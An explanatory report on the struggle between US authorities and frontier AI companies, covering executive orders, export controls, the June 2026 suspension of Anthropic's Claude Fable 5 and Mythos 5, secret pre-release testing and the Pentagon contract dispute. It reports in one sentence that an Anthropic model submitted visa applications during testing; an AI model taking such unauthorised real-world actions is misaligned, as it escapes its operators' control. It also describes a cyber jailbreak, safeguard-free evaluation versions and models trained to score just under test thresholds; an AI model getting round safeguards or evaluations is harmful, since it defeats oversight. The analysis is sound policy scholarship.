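# The power struggle between governments and AI companies in the United States

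## What are governments and AI companies fighting over?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write software, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the United States, a few private companies train the leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Federal agencies buy these models for office work, intelligence and war. Federal and state officials also want a say in what the companies may build and sell, while the companies want to keep some say over how customers, including the government, use their products. Much of the political conflict over AI since 2023 comes from the government's double role as customer and regulator.

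### Who builds frontier models, and why the government does not

The definition of a "frontier" model keeps changing, and federal officials have tried two ways to set one. One is to measure computation. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It covered "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or escape human oversight by deception. Because those abilities can't be measured before a model exists, the order also set a temporary threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations spent on training. It set the threshold for a large computing cluster at 10²⁰ operations per second. A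 cluster of that size running at full speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations, though real training runs take longer.

A model's size is easy to measure in advance, but it is a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, compares xAI's Grok 4 with a small model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that does about as well on several benchmarks with nearly ninety times fewer parameters. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead told agencies to identify "covered frontier models" through classified tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. The order did not define the term, as Congress's research office, the Congressional Research Service, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It gave the agencies until 1 August 2026 to do so.

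Companies build nearly all leading AI models, wherever one draws the line for "leading." Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI, a research group, recorded for 2025, industry produced 87 and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch picks the models by hand, so the list is not a full count. Chips partly explain why companies dominate. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's hardware supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. That capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a buyer that stops adding chips quickly falls behind. Skilled people are also scarce. The United States has more AI talent than any other country, but the number of researchers and developers moving there has dropped 89% since 2017, so agencies and companies are competing for a pool of workers that newcomers replenish slowly.

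Money is also part of the struggle. By Stanford HAI's count, investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about fourteen times the roughly $20.4 billion the federal government committed to AI contracts, grants and similar agreements over the twelve years from 2013 to 2024. Worldwide, private AI investment grew 127.5% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's online summary, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

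Public spending looks even smaller when only research is counted. Figures in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House report to Congress, add up to about $4.2 billion of federal AI research in fiscal year 2025. The president requested $2.8 billion for 2026. Federal research spending across all fields, including medicine, weapons and space, was an estimated $192.2 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Investors put about 1.5 times that amount into AI alone.

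The comparison is imperfect, though correcting it would not close a gap of sixty-odd to one. Investors' money pays for data centres, salaries and sales as well as research, and Congress need not follow a budget request. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* notes that Congress largely preserved core research funding when it finished the 2026 budget in January, and that the president then renewed his proposed cuts for 2027 and deepened some of them. AI is treated better than other fields. R&D World reported that the 2027 proposal protects AI while cutting $1.1 billion from the Energy Department's science office, and Scientific American reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, pledged to spend $5 billion on AI in science while overall research funding falls.

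The federal government has not really tried to close the gap with private AI companies. Its AI research "intentionally complements industry investments", according to the National Science and Technology Council. In practice, that means basic methods, security, test environments and standards. Stanford HAI counts 41 state-backed AI supercomputers in North America by 2025, but private clusters hold most of the world's large-scale capacity, and public bodies often use those clusters through commercial cloud services. An agency that wants a frontier model therefore has to get it from a company.

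The Pentagon is the biggest federal customer, accounting for about 74% of the $810 million that agencies spent on AI contracts and similar purchasing agreements in 2024. Three days after signing the June 2026 order, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available" to their staff, as the Congressional Research Service describes it. But even if federal purchases have grown several-fold since 2024, they are small beside what investors supply to the companies, so the government's main leverage over a frontier developer is probably its legal powers and the damage that a public quarrel can do.

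### How a company keeps control after a sale

Unlike someone who buys a truck, a customer who buys access to a frontier model usually receives only its answers, not the model itself.

The company first controls its model through training, which turns huge amounts of data into weights, the parameters that determine the model's behaviour. Further training teaches the model which requests to refuse, so customers get those refusals along with its abilities. The company also sets terms of use, a contract that lists forbidden uses. If a customer breaks the terms, the company can end the service or sue.

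Hosting a model helps a company enforce its contract with a customer. In 2025 the most common way to release a notable model was through an application programming interface (API), which was used for 45 of the 95 models counted by Stanford HAI. The customer's software sends requests over the internet to a model on computers that the company runs or rents. The company can screen, log or block those requests, or suspend the account. It can also replace the model with a newer one, even if the customer preferred the old one.

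AI companies have less power over their models in some arrangements. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run the models privately and remove their safeguards, a risk that Biden's order singled out. A military customer may insist on running a model inside a closed, classified network, where the company may see little of what users do. The company still decides what the next version will be like and whether to supply it.

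Secrecy adds to the companies' advantage. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outside inspectors therefore have to start with whatever the company chooses to share. This is also a problem for the government as a buyer, because it wants control over AI that it did not train. Trump's June 2026 memorandum told agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that it operates under the law and government policy.

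### The questions in dispute

One dispute is over who limits the government's own use of AI, since a company's terms may forbid something that the law allows. This is the issue in the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The government's best argument is that statutes, courts and elected officials set the limits on state power, and that a supplier should not add its own to a lawful military order. The company's best argument is that nobody has to sell a product for a purpose they consider dangerous, and that lawmakers wrote many of the existing limits before AI models could do what they now do.

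Developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release. Trump's June 2026 order asks companies to voluntarily let the government examine new models for 30 days before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get them. An earlier outline gave the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final text explicitly rules out any licence or advance approval. Supporters of leaving the decision with companies argue that developers know their models best and that an approval office would be slow in a field that changes monthly. Opponents reply that developers profit from release while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong.

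The Congressional Research Service noted that big developers may decline to take part in the voluntary scheme, agencies may define the covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Service suggested that Congress look at how the voluntary review and mandatory orders like this one affect each other.

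One dispute is over who writes the industry's rules. Congress could write them, state legislatures already do, and the president tries to through federal agencies. The companies write some themselves, most visibly in the voluntary White House Accord that six of them signed with Trump in September 2026. They can also help choose who writes the rules by spending on elections, as they did in the 2026 midterms.

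A person can side with the companies in some of these disputes and with the government in others, though people often treat them as one. The Trump administration declines to license new models but wants wide freedom to use them. Someone could consistently want the reverse, with strict public control over releases and a right for suppliers to refuse particular military uses. Anyone who thinks Anthropic was right to hold out against the Pentagon can still doubt that Anthropic should be the sole judge of whether its next model is safe.

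### What each part of government can do

The president acts mostly through executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies. An order can bind a company only if Congress has already passed a law giving the president that power. The next president can cancel an order by signing another.

Agencies apply the laws Congress has passed. The Commerce Department runs export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before sending certain technology abroad. In January 2025 it extended these controls to the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May, according to Stanford HAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The Pentagon does not regulate AI companies, but it writes its contracts with them.

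Presidents Biden and Trump differed in how far they tried to direct independent agencies on AI. Congress made the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) partly independent of the White House. Biden's 2023 order encouraged such commissions to act but did not require them to. Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 gave their chairmen direct instructions (White House, 2025). It told the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and the FTC chairman to issue a policy statement on how the ban on deceptive practices applies to AI models.

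Congress has the strongest tools but has used them least. It can impose duties on companies, override state law, raise or cut an agency's funding, and call officials and executives to testify. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which targets intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. That July, the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. Bills that would require testing certain models before release had not become law as of July 2026. Congress heard from 102 AI-related witnesses in 2025, up from 5 in 2017, by Stanford HAI's count. Industry's share of those witnesses rose from 13% to 37%, while the academic share fell to 15%.

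States can legislate on almost anything until a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, their rules. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The president cannot repeal such a law, but he can have it challenged in court. The December 2025 executive order set up an AI Litigation Task Force under the attorney general to bring these challenges, and raised the possibility of withholding federal funds from states whose laws the administration objects to.

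Courts get involved last, and only when somebody sues. They decide whether an official has exceeded the powers that Congress or the Constitution grants, whether federal law overrides state law, and whether a company owes money to someone its product has hurt. They can block a president's order within days, but they can't design a testing regime for frontier models.

### What accountability means

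Governments and AI companies tend to call each other unaccountable, often without saying what accountability would require. Accountability is a duty to explain one's decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. Whether an arrangement provides it depends on who must explain, to whom, by what standard, and what happens if the explanation is not good enough.

Biden's 2023 order meets the first parts of that test fairly well and the rest badly. It required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the Commerce Department. But it set no minimum result that a model had to reach, and its reporting section attached no consequence to a bad one. Trump's 2026 review uses a narrower standard, cyber capability, and covers only the developers that volunteer. With licences ruled out, a poor result does not by itself block a release.

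Boards and investors can remove most AI company executives, but investors judge them mainly by the value of the company, and members of the public harmed by a model have no say in the decision. Government officials answer to Congress, courts and voters under public law, which is a better standard for most purposes. But secrecy can hide a military use of AI from the people who are supposed to judge it, and voters in an election can only judge an administration as a whole.

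Democratic control is related to accountability but more demanding. It is the power of citizens to set and change the rules for a decision through elections, legislatures and courts. A company could be fully accountable to a security agency under a classified test, and the public would still not know what the test was or how to change it.

### From voluntary commitments to deregulation, 2023 to 2025

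Federal policy on frontier AI began with promises that no statute required. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed at the White House to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks, to protect their model weights and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. A company that broke its promises risked embarrassment and perhaps an FTC complaint, since a false public promise can count as a deceptive practice.

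Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, made part of this mandatory. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from developers on their training plans, on who held the model weights and how they were protected, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the government published guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any test results on biological weapons, software attacks, influence operations and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. The reporting section did not give any official the power to stop a release. The rest of the order was much broader, covering civil rights, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI.

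Even so, critics questioned its legal basis. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production and demand information for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for concrete shortages and production crises, and that Biden had stretched it into a general power to regulate AI. The order's rationale was that the country needed to verify the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI for defence and critical infrastructure. That rationale is a stretch as a basis for steering an industry, but much less of one for a section that mostly asked companies for information. Trump's revocation of the order left the legal question unsettled.

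Alongside the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, reached agreements in 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not make the test results public and left out the other frontier developers.

Trump rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered that aim. Until they could make those changes,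 they were to grant every exemption the rules allowed. The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its guidance to agencies on AI, and senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which appeared that July.

This turn is usually called deregulation, which is accurate in the sense that developers have fewer duties, but the federal government kept issuing AI-related regulations at about the same pace as before. Stanford HAI counted 58 in 2025, 28 of them from the Executive Office of the President. The Congressional Research Service also sees a shift in focus from AI safety, in the sense of making models act in line with human values, towards security against attackers. When Trump later asked for early access to new models, in June 2026, some of the tasks he gave the agencies resembled those in the order he had revoked, but without the duty to report.

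## What can the government force an AI company to do?

No federal statute expressly lets an official order a company to withdraw or change an AI model because it is dangerous. Officials who want to do that must rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes, mostly to supply armies and to keep military technology from adversaries. The government can use the Defense Production Act to make a company produce something or disclose information, and export control law to make it stop supplying something. Federal testing of new models is voluntary, although officials have hinted at possible consequences for companies that refuse.

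### The Defense Production Act

The Act dates from the Korean War. It gives its powers to the president, who delegates them to department heads.

To issue a priority order, officials decide that a government contract is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, and the purchasing agency attaches a rating to its order. The supplier must then fill that order before any unrated one. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The Act shields the supplier from claims by customers whose deliveries the order delayed. To control how a product reaches civilian buyers generally, the president must meet a higher standard by finding that the product is scarce and critical, and that the military can't otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting the market.

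Commerce Department regulations let a supplier turn down a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale. These exceptions hardly matter for steel but could matter a great deal for AI. The government could probably make a developer serve the Pentagon first when computing capacity is short, since that only decides which customers wait. It is much less clear whether the government could make a developer train a new version of its model without the usual refusals. The company would argue that this is a product it has never sold, and the government would argue that it is the same product without an unacceptable condition. Pentagon officials raised this question but did not settle it when they threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026.

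The Act also lets the president demand information. Officials can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when they need the information to administer the Act, which includes studying the industries that defence depends on. They can use these powers without finding that there is an emergency. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Act to require reports from AI companies, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Trump revoked the order before the department finalized the rule.

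A company can resist a demand for information by arguing that it has too little to do with defence production, an objection the Mercatus Center made to Biden's order. That argument would probably be weak against a narrow request, such as one about a model's cyber abilities, now that the military uses these models. Even if the demand succeeds, officials only learn what the company is doing, and they need another law to stop it.

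### Export controls on chips and models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department the power to require licences for exports, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the licensing system. The department usually lists controlled items in public regulations, but it can also tell one company by private letter that a particular export now needs a licence. Trade lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. It takes effect without public notice or a chance to comment. A company that wilfully ignores it risks a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and its managers risk up to 20 years in prison.

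The Commerce Department has used letters to companies to restrict AI chip exports for years. In August 2022 it told Nvidia to get a licence before selling its best AI chips to China, and that October it turned the restriction into a public rule. In April 2025 another letter restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the earlier rules, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. That August, Trump used the government's power to withhold licences to bargain for money, saying Nvidia could sell the H20 to China if it gave the government 15% of the revenue.

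Unlike a chip, a model that the company hosts doesn't have to cross a border to reach a foreign customer. Export law can still apply inside the United States, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally left deemed exports out of its controls on emerging technology because it worried about the effect on American business.

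A company can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. Suing is harder than usual because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts normally use to strike down arbitrary agency decisions. A company that sues mostly has to show that the department broke the Constitution or went beyond what the export statute allows.

### How Commerce took Claude Fable 5 offline

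On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a much smaller group. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse, particularly in cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 lacks some of them, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called the administration. An Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, that might let attackers use Fable 5 for cyber operations (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

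Commerce acted the next day. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June it received a directive barring every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*, a law firm's review of the new restrictions.

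Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, reports that the company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. This is plausible because many people reach a model through other companies' software, and API requests do not normally include the user's nationality. The suspension of Fable 5 in June was a direct result of the export controls, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported at the time.

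The two sides disagree about whether the jailbreak justified the export controls. Officials had found ways to bypass the safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). By his account, the government used its legal power only after the company refused its request.

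Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It said testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak.

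If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the controls barely hindered attackers, who could have switched models, but cut off people who use AI to defend their systems. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The government would have had good reason to act within hours if a jailbreak gave foreign intelligence services Mythos-level help, but not if it only repeated what rival models already did.

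The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June, after daily talks, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), which describes a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026) reports that Anthropic also added a safeguard against the technique that had worried officials.

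Fable 5 was offline for 18 days. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) cited the episode as a reason to give the government options between those two extremes. A more limited order might have required Anthropic to fix the flaw by a deadline or restricted only the cyber functions.

### Did export law allow it?

Lutnick's letter cited two sources of authority. The 2018 Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding such a risk. The problem was that the order covered every foreigner in the world,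 including Canadians and Britons, while the regulation concerned only a handful of countries.

The department also had to take the new step of treating the model itself as an export. The January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration dropped, had covered only model weights. The export statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.

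The other was remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if the foreigners did not receive the underlying technology or code. Businesses relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give Commerce the power to control remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought Commerce lacked it.

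Commerce's best reply is that export controls are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries, and a hostile intelligence officer gets a model's capabilities whether he downloads it or sends it prompts. This argument makes good sense as policy but is weaker legally, because an agency's powers depend on what Congress wrote, and Commerce itself had interpreted the law the other way for more than a decade.

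Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The controls ended on 30 June, taking away most of what Legion could win, so a court may well not rule on Commerce's authority. This helps the government, which can impose a legally doubtful restriction, get the commitments it wants, and lift the restriction before a judge rules.

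Export rules also give the government less power over developers that publish their models, because the rules generally do not cover technology that its owner has published. Once a developer puts its model's weights on the internet for anyone to download, the Commerce Department has little left to control and cannot recall the copies. A company that keeps its model on its own computers, usually the safer arrangement, is much easier to shut down.

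### Testing models before release

Federal evaluators normally get access to unreleased models by agreement. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. A developer can decline to take part, and CAISI has no power to block a release.

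The White House has since set up a second arrangement that gives the security agencies the main role. Trump refused to sign a draft in May. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide, after consulting other officials, which models do well enough on the classified cyber tests to be covered. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may submit it for the 30-day review and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get it next.

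The agencies finished the framework by 1 August, but the White House did not publish it. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Trump's order let officials share the test results with developers as they saw fit, and did not classify the framework itself. When reporters pointed this out, a White House official replied, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

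The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. Hostile developers could learn from a published test of hacking ability what American evaluators look for, and a company could train its model to score just below the threshold. But that case does not justify hiding who decides, how long a decision takes, or how a company can dispute it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). They argued that secrecy favours the biggest companies, which had seen the framework, over the smaller and open-source developers whom officials had mostly left out.

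Outsiders also can't tell whether the reviews work. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' September article *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

### Is voluntary testing voluntary?

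Participation under Trump's order is legally voluntary, so a developer that refuses owes no fine. But the order's ban on mandatory licences applies only to the section it appears in. Another clause preserves every agency's existing powers, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence for Fable 5.

In practice, the answer depends on the company. Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols for its future models, and Lutnick can bring back the controls if it doesn't, so cooperation has become close to a condition of doing business. OpenAI was under no such order, but on the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested the limited release, which OpenAI described as short-term.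 Nobody outside the talks can say how much Fable 5's fate influenced that decision, but OpenAI's executives almost certainly knew about it.

In an October 2026 interview, Emil Michael extended the threat to any AI company that doesn't cooperate, vowing to use export controls and other executive tools, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new AI task force, and manages the government's relations with the AI companies. He mentioned Justice Department enforcement and cited what the administration did in June as proof that it would act. He did not define cooperation. It might mean fixing a known flaw, which few people would object to, or agreeing to whatever officials ask for.

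Jawboning is informal pressure by officials, backed by the threat of formal action. It is often legal, and often useful. For example, an official can avoid a court case by calling a company about a dangerous flaw in its product and warning that he will use his powers if it does nothing. But in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the First Amendment bars officials from coercing private parties in order to punish or suppress views the government dislikes. An AI developer that wanted to use this rule against an official would have to show that he was targeting its opinions, not its security practices. That would be hard to prove if he made the threat by telephone and kept his reasons private.

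The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, bases its objection on this lack of reasons. It argues that no published threshold defines when a company has failed to meet its commitments, that no agency is clearly responsible for judging this, and that the executive can pull a model without explanation. Cato also considers AI development and use closely tied to expression that the First Amendment protects. A president who thought a model too "woke", or blamed it for misinformation, could call it a security risk and punish the company for its speech. Juan Londoño, a Cato policy analyst, had warned in June that letting officials help choose trusted partners might allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

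Parts of this objection go too far. Under Trump's order, the NSA director decides which models the framework covers, and Lutnick signed the June letters himself. Cato's claim that a company cannot go to court is also too strong, since one of Anthropic's customers did. The stated reason in June was a cyber flaw, not anything Claude had said about politics.

The core of the objection still holds, because no published document identifies who decides that a company has failed to cooperate or what counts as failing. The government would send the same letter whether its motive was security or politics, and the public would struggle to tell which it was. A political motive is a real concern in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply chain risk in a separate dispute.

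The administration has a serious case for keeping its discretion. New models can do things nobody planned for when the last rules appeared, and writing a regulation often takes longer than a model's useful life. If a model is helping attackers today, a fixed procedure with weeks of notice gives them more time. The Commerce Department's spokesman, Benno Kass, pointed out that the department had worked through its concerns about Mythos in two weeks. Michael said the public could "count on" the president to act urgently if there was a real problem. The administration also argues that it gets more from working with companies than from regulating them. The vice president made this argument at the launch of the White House Accord, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

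The government could still act quickly under published rules. Congress could let Commerce suspend a model immediately, but require it to give the company its evidence within days and defend the decision before a judge soon after. Courts handle temporary restraining orders in much the same way. Anthropic takes a similar position. In its statement condemning the June directive, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Michael compared companies that ask for regulation to drunk drivers who want someone else to stop the car, according to SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*. The criticism is fair, since any of these companies could slow down now, but a general rule would also restrain its competitors.

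The task force has continued to press AI companies. In October it told them to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and this incident prompted the task force's first action, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The task force was still negotiating in December. At a meeting on December 3, the companies that had signed the Accord accepted dates for setting up internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

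### Can the government tell a company what to call its product?

Trump has ordered the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". After the November 2026 midterm elections, he said the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory. A president can choose the words his own departments use, but private companies have a constitutional right to choose theirs, with exceptions.

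The SEC could define "super intelligence" in a regulation, issue guidance, or have its staff question companies that write "AI" in their filings. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, such as their earnings. They are more suspicious when the government chooses how a business must describe something. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of an SEC rule that made companies state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a reference to minerals that fund the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

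"Super intelligence" would be harder to defend than that phrase, because it is a claim about a product's capability, and many of the people who build these systems would call it false. Even without a rule, the SEC's staff could get much of the same result by repeatedly questioning a company's wording. Many companies would change two words rather than fight the agency that reviews their filings.

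## Who decides how the military may use a company's AI?

The Pentagon can choose its suppliers and companies can decline to sell to it, so any deal requires both sides to agree on what the military may do with the product. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree, and the government responded by trying to shut the company out of federal work and the defence industry.

### What Anthropic sold, and on what terms

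American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the military had its own version, Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), her ruling in a lawsuit Anthropic brought after relations broke down. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret projects. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into work across the armed forces.

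Google, OpenAI and xAI got agreements of the same size. Besides supplying software, all four companies agreed to brief officials on new models, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of AI they had not yet built, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The news site sued to get more than 400 pages of contract documents.

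Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended both bans in February 2026 (Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets with no human involved, and he did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those now used in Ukraine.

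### The ultimatum of February 2026

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider rollout of Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". It asked the same of OpenAI, which spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment before agreeing to put ChatGPT on the platform, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026).

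On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every AI contract. In an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to the contracts. Defense One (2026) explained that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that applies to military force in general.

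Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael traded emails and draft clauses for three months. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the most detailed account of their disagreements. He sides with Anthropic and relies partly on private sources, so his account needs some caution. He reports that the Pentagon offered to keep human oversight of the AI, and the ability to switch it off, "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought this wording would let the Pentagon decide that oversight wasn't appropriate. Late in the talks, Anthropic offered to allow work under the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as long as Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of outside data about Americans. The Pentagon was willing to change other wording but insisted on that analysis.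 If thezvi's account is right, the talks failed more over analysing Americans' data than over autonomous weapons.

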